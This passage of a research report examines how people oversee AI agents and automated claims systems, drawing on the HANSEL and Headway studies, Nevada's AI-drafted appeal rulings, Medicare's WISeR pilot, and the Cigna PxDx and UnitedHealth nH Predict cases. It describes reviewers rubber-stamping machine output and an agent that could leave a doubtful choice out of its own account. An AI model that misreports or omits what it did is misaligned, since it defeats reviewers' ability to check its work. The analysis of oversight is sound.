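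An empty display can be informative, though. When asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, an agent answered from "domain knowledge" without visiting any page that supported its choice. HANSEL has no evidence page to show in such a case, so the user can see at a glance that evidence is missing. A claims package built this way would show the reviewer that the agent had skipped a check.

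### Approving the plan or watching the work

People use all of these displays after the agent has finished, but they can also oversee an agent before then. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies for doing so with 48 participants, who supervised agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person stayed involved.

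The choice of strategy affected how often participants met a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they could correct a visible one. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but participants' ability to step in did not improve as much. People needed to recognise when a judgement was required, as well as have the controls to intervene. No strategy was rated best on every subjective measure.

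In the simple model of review, planning mostly lowered *e*, the share of work that goes wrong, and did much less to raise *a*, the chance that a person catches a visible error. Lowering *e* is still useful, because a household whose claim the agent handles correctly doesn't need an alert reviewer.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single step. For example, a reviewer might rightly approve a plan to search the weather records for the date and address of the loss, but that wouldn't prevent the agent from later typing in the wrong suburb.

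For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. After fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Data & Society (2026) similarly treats auditing afterwards as one necessary practice, alongside steering the agent in advance and monitoring it live.

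A developer who gives a coding agent a restrictive instruction also reviews the code it produces. In claims work, different people do these two jobs. The claims reviewer opens a completed package, and someone else in the company has chosen which databases the agent consults and what it may do when one of them returns nothing. If reviewers keep finding the same fault, they need a way to get those settings changed, because approving or returning individual packages won't change them.

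### What each display lets a reviewer verify

No experiment has compared all four common forms of display on the same cases, but we can still work out from the food claim what each one makes possible.

| Display | What the reviewer can verify | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Whether the refusal follows from the stated findings | Whether the agent made the checks, and on what input |
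| Full trace | Which queries the agent sent and what came back | Sources it never consulted, and wrong data from a working tool |
| Requirements and assumptions | Whether the agent applied the right tests, and which choices it made without asking | A tick that merely repeats the agent's mistaken account |
| Finding linked to its source | Whether that source, with those search settings, supports the finding | Evidence that the selection left out, and other sources |

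The full trace contains the most information, but it takes longer to read, and participants in the studies read it selectively. Eight of the 12 participants in the flowchart study were asked which display would best help them verify an answer, and on average they ranked the full step display first, although the whole group had ranked it last for general preference. The students who used HANSEL rated the step list 3.4 out of 5 for usefulness and plain source links 3.1, compared with 4.8 for the highlighted evidence. People's preferences are weak evidence of what helps them catch errors, as the confidence ratings have already shown.

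A list of assumptions can reveal a kind of error that is easy to miss in the other displays. Suppose the nearest weather station was out of order on the day of the power cut and the agent used one 40 kilometres away. The trace would contain both queries, but a reviewer could easily overlook them. A linked source would open the distant station's record, which does show a calm afternoon. A list entry that reads "used the station 40 km away because the nearest had no data" puts the doubtful choice where the reviewer will see it. In the experiments, however, the researchers wrote these entries by hand, and an agent that left the substitution out of its summary could also leave it off the list.

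The yellow question mark is just as useful for refusals, because it can distinguish a record of a calm day from a missing record that the agent has reported as "no matching event". This works only if the display bases the mark on the database's reply, not on the agent's description of that reply.

These displays work best in combination, and the final designs in both projects combined them. Every participant in the checklist and HANSEL comparisons had access to the full list of steps, so the experiments compare ways of arranging evidence that people could already reach. Neither measures how much a reviewer gains from having a trace instead of a bare summary. If an insurer's reviewers see only a summary, attaching evidence might help them much more than these experiments found, or they might not open it.

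### Trained reviewers with little time

Claims reviewers have some advantages over the people in these studies. Participants who had never compared aquarium passes had to work out what a correct answer required, and some changed their minds halfway through. A policy already states much of what a claim requires. Its conditions are the same for thousands of claims, so an insurer could write one careful list of requirements for spoiled food and use it in every package. Participants also complained that the checklist display took a lot of learning, but someone who uses it daily would soon get past that. A trained handler may also notice that the agent never looked for an outage notice, even if the display has no place for one.

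Training doesn't give reviewers more time, though. In the earlier example of a storm that sends 3,000 food claims to ten reviewers, each reviewer has 300 packages to check in a seven-hour day, or 84 seconds for each. Participants using HANSEL averaged 130 seconds on the answers they got right, and those in the checklist study spent more than three and a half minutes. At 168 seconds per package, a reviewer would finish 150 in a day. The better display, at 130 seconds, would raise that to about 194, which is still more than 100 short. Reviewers would probably check familiar packages faster than participants checked unfamiliar web tasks, but with 84 seconds for each, they will also do much less of the independent searching that may have raised accuracy in the experiments.

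The participants were also looking for errors. They all knew that their task was to judge correctness, and half of the answers in the checklist and HANSEL comparisons were wrong. A researcher was present throughout the HANSEL comparison, which Zhang and colleagues think may have encouraged more checking than usual. A reviewer whose last 50 packages were fine may be reassured enough by a row of green ticks to end the review.

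Reviewing at high volume affects people in ways that a one-hour experiment can't capture. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors for three months as they reviewed large numbers of AI conversations. A filter for choosing which conversations to focus on made the work more stimulating, and the tutors valued being able to share cases with colleagues. They remained unsure whether their interventions made any difference, and the study concludes that an interface can't tell overseers this if they never learn what happened next. Claims reviewers may lack this feedback too.

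With a heavy caseload, reviewers can compare related claims instead of checking each one separately. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then presenting the whole batch for review, so that people can evaluate related actions together. For food claims, the unit could be every claim from one suburb on one day. If the agent proposes paying 40 households in the same few streets and refusing one for "no matching event", a reviewer can spot the odd refusal before opening a trace. No one appears to have tested this on claims, and it would not reveal an error that affects the whole batch. For example, if the weather database is missing the storm, the agent will refuse all 41 claims and the batch will look consistent.

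## Studies of reviewers at work

No published study appears to have followed claims reviewers in their daily work with AI agents. The closest match comes from Headway, an American mental health company that began showing its auditors an AI's recommendations partway through 2025.

### Chart audits at Headway

Headway's network of 80,000 providers handles more than a million patient visits a month. Its auditors read the notes that providers write about a patient's first assessment, and providers whose notes fall short are trained and evaluated again. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares the work of ten auditors before and after the change. All ten were licensed therapists with at least three years in practice. To qualify as auditors, they had to match an expert consensus on at least 90% of the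 items in a set of training notes.

The auditors mark each note pass or fail on 13 items, such as whether the provider recorded any history of trauma, asked about suicidal thoughts, or planned a treatment supported by evidence. From August 2025, they saw a language model's verdict on each item before giving their own. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, extracted the relevant passages from the note, used them to choose pass or fail, and wrote a short reason citing them. On safety items such as self-harm, it had to search the note explicitly and record when it found nothing.

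| | Without AI (April–July 2025) | With AI (August–September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 9,711 | 2,677 |
| Pass-or-fail decisions | 126,243 | 34,801 |
| Average time per note | 8.77 minutes | 8.06 minutes |

The mean pass rate rose by about 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.2), but individual changes were as large as 35 points in either direction, with a standard deviation of about 10. McLeod and colleagues describe these as changes per auditor, but they are probably changes per auditor on a single item, such as how often one person passed notes on trauma history. Their scatterplot has a point for each auditor on each item, and they report that no auditor's results were extreme overall. Also, if the changes in ten auditors' overall rates had varied that much, the confidence interval would extend about 7 points either side of the mean, but it extends only about 1.4.

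The large changes in pass rates occurred where auditors agreed with the AI more than 90% of the time. Where they agreed less often, pass rates stayed close to the old level. Among the items with very high agreement, pass rates fell substantially on evidence-based treatment plans and rose on trauma history, self-harm history and history of harm to others.

### Improvement or deference

Part of this pattern follows from how the two measures are related. An auditor who agrees with the AI on at least 90% of notes can't have a pass rate more than 10 points away from the AI's on the same notes. Suppose the AI passes 80% of notes on some item, and two auditors used to pass 60% and 95%. If both now agree with it every time, the first auditor's pass rate rises by 20 points, the second's falls by 15, and their average rises by only 2.5. So if auditors with different standards all adopted the AI's,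 their individual pass rates would shift a lot in both directions, but the mean would change little. They would also become more consistent with one another, which is a benefit if the AI's standard is right, but if it is wrong, they would all make the same mistake instead of different ones.

The study can't show which of these happened, as the trauma history item illustrates. Suppose auditors used to pass 70 of every 100 notes on this item and now pass 85 (invented figures). Providers may document trauma in several parts of a note, as McLeod and colleagues point out, so the AI may have found mentions in 15 notes that auditors used to overlook. Or the AI may have accepted vague remarks in those 15 notes that don't meet the standard, and the auditors may have agreed. The pass rate and the agreement rate would be the same either way. Telling the two apart would require knowing the right verdict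 on those notes, and the researchers had no independent expert reread them.

The study doesn't establish that agreement increased, either. McLeod and colleagues refer to an increase but report no agreement rate for the earlier notes, which auditors judged without seeing any AI output. They could have measured that rate by running the model on those notes. If it had been much lower than the rate when auditors saw the AI's verdicts, that would have been good evidence that auditors changed their verdicts after seeing the AI's, but not that they changed them for the worse.

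Other things may also have changed between the two periods. Headway trains providers who fail an audit, so the later notes may have been better. The patients or the auditors' instructions may also have changed, although McLeod and colleagues consider the process fairly stable. Better notes would not easily explain why pass rates on treatment plans fell, so the AI probably had some influence. The auditors also knew the AI was new and may have examined its output more closely than they would after a year.

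McLeod and colleagues recommend that future studies assign the AI's help at random, show its verdict only after the auditor has had a chance to judge the note, and have experts settle disagreements without knowing the source of each verdict. They also suggest reviewing items on which agreement is high and the pass rate has changed a lot. An insurer could do something similar at fairly low cost by comparing how often reviewers refused claims on each ground before and after it introduced the agent. Where the rate had jumped and reviewers almost never overrode the agent, an experienced handler would decide a sample of those claims from scratch.

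### Forty-three seconds a note

The AI saved auditors about 43 seconds per note, or 8%. Hollard claims that AI summaries cut review time by 70%, though for different work, and the much smaller saving at Headway suggests that its auditors still read much of the note themselves. The average saving doesn't prove this, because review times varied so widely that their standard deviation was larger than the mean. Some auditors may have read closely while others clicked through. The confidence interval for the saving (17 to 68 seconds) is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every review as independent although ten people did all of them.

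Some of the researchers are affiliated with Headway, so the company was partly evaluating its own system, though the paper openly discusses the possibility of deference. The audits did not decide payment. Headway gave its auditors no targets for refusing payment and no incentive to fail more notes, whereas an insurer saves money when a claim is refused. Auditors also had all the evidence in one document. If the AI found no mention of self-harm, an auditor could check by rereading the note, but a claims reviewer who doubts a finding of "no matching event" has to search elsewhere. That probably makes a wrong recommendation harder to catch in claims work than it was at Headway.

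### What developers check when they can't check everything

Pass rates don't show what reviewers looked at, but the 17 software developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed in July and August 2025 described it. They relied on the agent's plan and on test results, and they also skimmed. One looked over the outline of each new function before releasing any code and questioned the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another made spot checks to see whether the agent had missed important files in its analysis. Most displays make such omissions difficult to check for, but this developer could do it because they knew which files mattered.

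Skimming works less well when the developer checks the agent's work only against the agent's own explanation. One developer described reading the agent's reasons alongside its changes and concluding that it "did the right thing based on what it said". This shows only that the agent's account is consistent, as are the refusal letter and the summary in the invented food claim.

Several developers did the least checking in areas they knew little about. One admitted that they usually trusted the model about unfamiliar software libraries. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". A third gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. Such agreement is some evidence that the result is correct, but two agents that query the same weather database will both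 miss a storm that the database did not record.

Developers also read more closely when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a large existing system, because colleagues would make decisions based on how well the developer understood it. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewers who divide their attention this way would give little of it to a spoiled-food claim.

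When developers asked an agent to fix a fault, they felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts too. A claims reviewer who returns a package faces the same problem unless the new version marks what has changed. Without those marks, returning the package leads to a second full review, which the reviewer could avoid by approving it.

Dhanorkar and Passi regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. They didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through, and the developers may have described their own habits generously. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly. Unlike claims reviewers, the developers could also choose which tasks to delegate and how to divide them up, and most chose small tasks that were easy to check.

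### Draft rulings on unemployment appeals in Nevada

Nevada's employment agency has contracted with Google for a system that drafts rulings on unemployment benefits appeals. When someone appeals a benefits decision, a state employee called an appeals referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written ruling within 30 days. Under the new process, the AI reviews the hearing material, checks the relevant law and drafts the ruling, which the referee must sign before it takes effect. A referee who disagrees revises the draft, and the agency investigates the discrepancy, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

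A referee who both holds the hearing and signs the decision has an advantage over most claims reviewers. They have heard the witnesses and probably formed a view before seeing the draft, so they can weigh the draft against that view. The physicians who answered before they saw GPT-4's advice were in a similar position.

In 2024 the agency's information technology administrator told The Nevada Independent that a written ruling took three hours on average by hand and five minutes with AI. In March 2026 the agency said a ruling took from 10 minutes to several hours by hand, and a spokesperson said human review could add 10 to 30 minutes to the AI's five, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. On those figures, a ruling that took three hours by hand would take 35 minutes at most, a saving of about 80%, but one that took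 10 minutes by hand would take at least 15.

A critic quoted in the headline of Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* argued that the savings appear only if the review is "very cursory". That may be too strong for long cases. If a referee spent most of the three hours writing, 30 minutes could be enough to check a draft against a hearing they remember. But if they spent most of it reading evidence, a 30-minute review would have to skip most of that reading.

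The agency's own account of the results is hard to rely on. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), Nevada DETR's entry for a technology award, claims that the tool cut turnaround time by up to 75% and "significantly improved" consistency. But in March 2026 the tool's release was still weeks away, because its accuracy had been lower than the agency wanted. The 2025 figures therefore can't describe ordinary use and presumably come from tests or a limited trial. The entry gives no error rate or override rate.

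The contract required a 90% success rate, as judged by state workers. At that minimum, one draft in ten would reach the referee with the wrong result, twice the 5% assumed in the earlier model of review. The agency tested the tool on old appeals, which is a reasonable design because referees had decided those cases without seeing the AI's draft. During testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had been fixed, and that teaching the AI to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought".

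Once referees work from the drafts, signing every draft unread would produce a perfect score on this measure. A dashboard that compares an AI with the decisions its reviewers approved has the same weakness, and McLeod and colleagues describe a similar problem at Headway. The agency could avoid it by having a second referee rule on a random sample of appeals without seeing a draft.

An error that a referee signs may also be hard to undo. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (Fordham IPLJ, 2024) notes that a Nevada district court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. State senator Skip Daly told The Nevada Independent that he expected reliance to grow with familiarity: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." The agency's published figures would not show that change.

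### Prior authorization under WISeR

The American government is running a much larger trial in original Medicare, the part of Medicare that it administers itself. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, began in January 2026 in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, and initially covers 13 medical services. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, explains in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) that one company in each state receives providers' requests for approval before treatment and decides them using its own technology and clinical expertise. A provider can instead treat the patient first, in which case the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

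Each company in Medicare's AI pilot runs its own proprietary algorithm, and licensed clinicians finalize any denial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*. Requiring a clinician for denials puts human review where a later check is least likely to correct a mistake. The requirement doesn't show how much of the AI's reasoning the clinician sees or how long the review lasts.

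According to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, the Washington Post reported that the company in Texas approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician reviewed those it had not approved. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests they reviewed, or 58%. If the software had recommended refusing all 38, this would be a very high override rate and strong evidence against rubber-stamping. But the software may only have set aside requests it couldn't approve, without recommending a decision, and providers may have sent missing records before the physician's review. The figures also don't show whether the remaining 16 refusals were right.

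More detail comes from about 1,000 pages of government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. EFF is a critic of WISeR, so its selection and reading of the records are partisan, but the figures come from the programme's own reports. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved, and Medicare required it to submit a corrective action plan. A high refusal rate is a reason to have someone independent decide a sample of those requests again, though it doesn't prove error, because the programme targets services that Medicare considers prone to waste.

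The records also show that Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told Medicare about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. An approval rate from such a period would not measure the quality of the requests or of the system.

Answers also took far longer than planned. Medicare says the companies should answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days, and providers in Ohio described patients waiting in pain. An insurer or agency that measured only the accuracy of its final decisions would miss the harm caused by these delays.

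Medicare pays the companies for a refusal unless the provider resubmits the request and wins approval within 120 days, and it takes the payment back if the provider delivers the service anyway and wins an appeal, according to the National Law Review. Under these rules, the companies lose the fee for a wrong refusal only if someone contests it. If providers under WISeR contest refusals as seldom as patients and doctors do in Medicare Advantage, the companies will keep their fees for most of the wrong ones. Medicare also adjusts payments for quality, but EFF reports that a low score reduces them by only 5% to 10%. Headway's auditors had no comparable reason to prefer one verdict.

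In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked Medicare for each state's decision times, appeal rates, and shares of requests approved, refused and dismissed. Those numbers would allow comparisons between states. To learn whether the clinicians' review adds anything, Medicare would also need the algorithm's recommendation for each request alongside the clinician's decision, and an independent decision on a sample of the requests.

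### Adjusters' own accounts

In 2026, Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, analysed comments about AI by occupation. Of the claims adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI, 98% were critical, compared with 53% across all jobs, according to Claims Journal (2026).

The 98% covers only adjusters who chose to post on Glassdoor and to mention AI. Because Glassdoor's reviewers choose to post, they aren't representative of the workforce, as Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) cautions. An adjuster whose software works well also has little reason to mention it. The gap between adjusters and other workers is more informative than the 98%, because people in every occupation choose whether to post, but it doesn't measure how often the tools are wrong.

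Adjusters have other reasons to dislike AI. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the analysis attributed very negative views to fear of replacement, pressure to use the tools, and damage to the quality of the work. Employment in the occupation fell 21% between May 2025 and May 2026, according to government data cited in TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026). Adjusters who expect to lose their jobs to a system may judge its mistakes harshly, but those mistakes may still be real.

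The individual accounts are more useful because they describe specific errors. In WIRED's *You Know Who Really Hates AI* (2026), Ahmad Jackson, who worked in claims at a large insurer, discussed its use of AI to take the first report of a loss. He said the system often misclassified claims, so adjusters had to send them to the right department. Its summaries also contained invented details, which he sometimes unknowingly passed on to claimants or their lawyers, who blamed him. Claims Journal quotes a complaint in a review about spending 15 to 20 minutes correcting the AI's mistakes.

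Jackson's account shows how errors can get past a reviewer who isn't trying to rubber-stamp anything. He found some only because he talked to people who knew the facts. Sandy Avina, a former adjuster who is now a consultant, described two faults that would be even harder to notice. A smudge on a lawyer's document can lead the AI to invent content, and a summary that omits an important detail from a medical report can produce the wrong payout. An adjuster would have to open the original document to catch either one, and medical files can be hundreds of pages long.

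## What investigations and lawsuits show about insurers' reviews

Reporters and courts can obtain records that insurers don't publish, such as those showing how many refusals one doctor signs in a month. But a complaint contains one side's allegations, and a judge deciding whether a case may continue usually assumes they are true for that decision.

The two best-documented cases concern American health insurers. Cigna's PxDx is a rule that matches codes, and UnitedHealth's nH Predict is a program that predicts how long a patient will need care. Neither is an agent, but in both cases the insurer says a person made the decision, and its critics say the software did.

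### How PxDx worked

PxDx stands for "procedure to diagnosis". The main public account of it is *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The investigation is based on internal Cigna documents and interviews with former employees, several of them anonymous.

Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it considered each one medically necessary. When a doctor billed for one of them, software checked the diagnosis against the list. If it matched, Cigna paid automatically. If it didn't, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said the medical directors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of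 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician, whose doctor suspected that his bone pain came from a lack of vitamin D. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter carried a medical director's signature. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

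A medical director who saw only the two codes could have confirmed that they didn't match but couldn't have found out why the patient needed the test, so this kind of review could not have caught the error. Access to records isn't sufficient either, since the second doctor, on the first appeal, cited van Terheyden's records and still upheld the refusal.

### Why cheap refusals matter

Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim before a medical director reviewed it. Cigna therefore found it cheaper to pay for an inexpensive test than to refuse it. Signing refusals in bulk removed this financial reason to pay small claims.

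In 2014 Cigna was paying for one nerve test in every case without review. According to an internal presentation, adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs. Cigna added it. The expected saving was roughly $135 per refusal, less than the few hundred dollars that an ordinary refusal could cost. If those estimates are right, Cigna would have lost money by reviewing each of these claims individually.

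An agent could have the same effect on small claims of other kinds. If it cuts the cost of preparing a refusal from $200 to $5 (invented figures), an insurer can afford to contest claims that it used to pay without question. Some of those claims will be unjustified, so contesting more claims isn't necessarily bad. But each new refusal needs a review that can find mistakes, and a long review reduces the savings.

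### What the 1.2 seconds measure

Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each PxDx case, according to company documents reported by ProPublica. The documents covered two months in 2022, when the doctors used PxDx to refuse over 300,000 requests for payment. At that rate, the refusals took about 100 hours in total.

The 1.2-second figure is an average over refusals that doctors signed in batches. A doctor who signs 50 of them in a minute averages 1.2 seconds each without looking at the claims one by one. If the documents recorded the time correctly, the doctors can't have read most of the claims in any detail, but they could have read a few. In 20 minutes, a doctor could study four files for five minutes each and sign 996 other refusals unread, which gives the same average.

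In its statement in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna called the allegation about the 1.2 seconds inaccurate but gave no figure of its own.

The number of refusals provides a check that doesn't depend on how Cigna measured time. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to an internal spreadsheet. Two months contain about 320 working hours. Even if this doctor had done nothing else, the average could not have exceeded ten seconds per claim. At one minute each, the same refusals would have taken about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. (Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that the spreadsheet counts refusals. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about it.)

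An insurer's regulator could make the same calculation for any reviewer. Review time alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, but the number of decisions a person signs limits the average time they could have spent on each. If the number is high enough, they would not have had time to read anything.

### Cigna's account

Three days after patients sued over PxDx in July 2023, Cigna (2023) described it as software that matches codes and "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Comparing codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, but Cigna is right that it need not involve AI. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using the process to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary.

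*The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, an undated statement by Cigna, says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the software automatically approves and pays 94% of the claims it checks. A doctor whose claim Cigna refuses can resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna says Medicare also refuses some claims because of their diagnosis codes, without offering the treating doctor a conversation with a medical director. ProPublica reports that the public programmes' system stops wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject payment on medical grounds.

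The 94% measures how often the codes match. The software would approve that share automatically whether the medical directors upheld every proposed refusal or reversed half of them. Judging the directors' review requires knowing how many of the other 6% of claims they decided to pay, and Cigna's statement doesn't include that number.

Cigna also disputes that its doctors sign without reviewing. In the scheduling report, Cigna says the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could approve the refusal if they agreed with it. That list doesn't include the patient's medical records. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked basic information such as race and gender.

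Cigna's best argument is that its doctors could rely on coverage policies that already reflected the medical research. A fixed rule treats the same codes the same way every time, so a group of experts can examine the rule once instead of having one doctor examine it for each of 121,000 claims. If the rule is sound and the codes are right, the doctor may have little left to decide.

This defence would be much weaker for an agent. An agent may search the right suburb for one household and the wrong suburb for the next, and nobody can catch that mistake by approving the agent's instructions in advance. Someone who signed an agent's refusals in bulk would therefore let through individual errors that a matching rule can't make. PxDx shows that an insurer can have a doctor sign every refusal while leaving the doctor only seconds for each, though it doesn't show how often agents make such errors.

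### The lawsuits over PxDx

The main court ruling came in March 2025, in a proposed class action that Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients had brought. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. The company argued that it had kept this promise because medical directors operated PxDx. Drozd rejected that reading, writing that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. He added that the doctors allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm if they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request.

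The judge interpreted the plan's wording on the assumption that the allegations were true. He did not find that Cigna's doctors had spent 1.2 seconds per claim or that PxDx had made the decisions. His one factual finding, in Cigna's favour, was based on a sworn statement from the company that three of the six plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung, had never had claims refused through PxDx. The plaintiffs offered no evidence against it, so those three could not continue with the parts of the lawsuit about PxDx.

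The judge also dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits, because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. The remaining dispute is whether Cigna used the kind of review it had promised. Either side could win whether or not the refusals were medically wrong, so the result wouldn't show what share of wrong refusals Cigna's doctors caught.

The evidence the two sides exchange could be more informative. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and several of its witnesses had testified, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed that the last company representative testify in mid-October and that the patients ask the court by 29 October to let them represent a wider class. The court still had to approve those dates and had earlier set the trial for November 2027. A second proposed class action over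 PxDx, Snyder v. Cigna, is under way in Connecticut and shares much of the evidence.

### nH Predict and the Lokken case

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns care after a hospital stay, mainly in skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and rehabilitation. A program called nH Predict estimates how long such a patient will need to stay. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth acquired. Press reports have described pressure on naviHealth's staff to keep patients' stays close to the estimate.

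The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to refuse coverage in breach of their Medicare Advantage contracts. UnitedHealth replies that the allegation rests on a "faulty premise" because the company doesn't use the program to make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves the question of whether it does for later in the case, and no court has yet decided it.

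As in the Cigna case, the surviving claims against UnitedHealth depend on the insurer's wording. Its coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, in a ruling that Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* dates to February 2025. He let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts and failed to act in good faith under them by allegedly using AI instead of clinical staff and physicians.

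UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the first exchange of evidence to the named patients and to whether nH Predict had replaced the doctors in their cases. The court refused. In March 2026 it ordered the company to disclose, among other things:

- documents about how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to supplant doctors' decisions
- projected savings on post-acute care claims, and documents on why UnitedHealth bought naviHealth to handle them
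- performance evaluations, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations
- documents from the internal AI Review Board that oversees nH Predict, and the names of its members

The court did not order UnitedHealth to hand over the program's data, rules or source code. According to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the order suggests that courts may require insurers to disclose how such tools work internally. The order supports this only for the tool's purpose and how staff used it. That information may be more useful than the source code for studying human review, because it could show whether a reviewer was free to disagree.

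The company told the court that thousands of current and former employees were involved in deciding when to issue notices that coverage would end, so the software probably didn't send the notices by itself. But that number doesn't show what happened to an employee who thought a patient needed care for longer than predicted.

The case is still some way from trial. In May 2026 the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set new deadlines for the patients' request to represent a wider class. On 1 September, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026), the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) says the company wanted to add a filed-rate defence, which generally bars damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator.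 The patients had objected that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier.

### The Senate report and the rise in refusals

In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers refuse care after a hospital stay. The Minnesota court cited the report's finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The court used the finding to explain why older records are relevant to the case, but did not rule on what caused the increase.

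The timing fits the patients' theory, but UnitedHealth may have changed other things when it brought in naviHealth, such as its policies or staff. The overall rate may also combine cases that involved nH Predict with cases that didn't. According to a sworn statement for the company, naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, both of which can provide care after a hospital stay.

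That exception allows a comparison. If refusals rose sharply for skilled nursing facilities but stayed level for the other two kinds of facility, the program would be a more likely cause. If they rose for all three, a general change in policy would be more likely. But the court rejected the patients' request for the company's policies and practices at the other two, because the patients had given no evidence that these could be relevant.

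Even a reliable estimate of the program's effect on refusals would not show whether the additional refusals were wrong. If an insurer had been paying for unnecessary weeks of care, more careful checks would also raise its refusal rate.

### Targets and scorecards

Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims, while ProPublica reports that they receive a monthly scorecard showing how fast they have cleared PxDx cases. These can both be true, because a doctor measured on speed gains nothing from the refusal itself. But when the software has already prepared a refusal, signing it is the quickest way to clear the case. Opening the patient's file takes time, so it would lower the doctor's score regardless of what the file contained.

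Setting staff a target for agreement with a prediction would do more damage, because it would also corrupt the evidence about whether the prediction was right. In a hypothetical case, a program predicts that a patient will need 14 days in a nursing facility, but her condition calls for 20. If a coordinator has to keep stays close to the prediction, coverage ends on day 14 and the patient goes home. The insurer's records then show that her actual stay matched the prediction, so the program appears more accurate the more strictly staff follow it.

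If a claims office graded reviewers on how often they agreed with an agent, a low override rate would no longer be even weak evidence that the agent was good. This is why the evaluation and pay records in the Lokken case matter. In deciding that they are relevant, the court did not find that UnitedHealth or naviHealth set a target for agreement.

### What appeal figures can show

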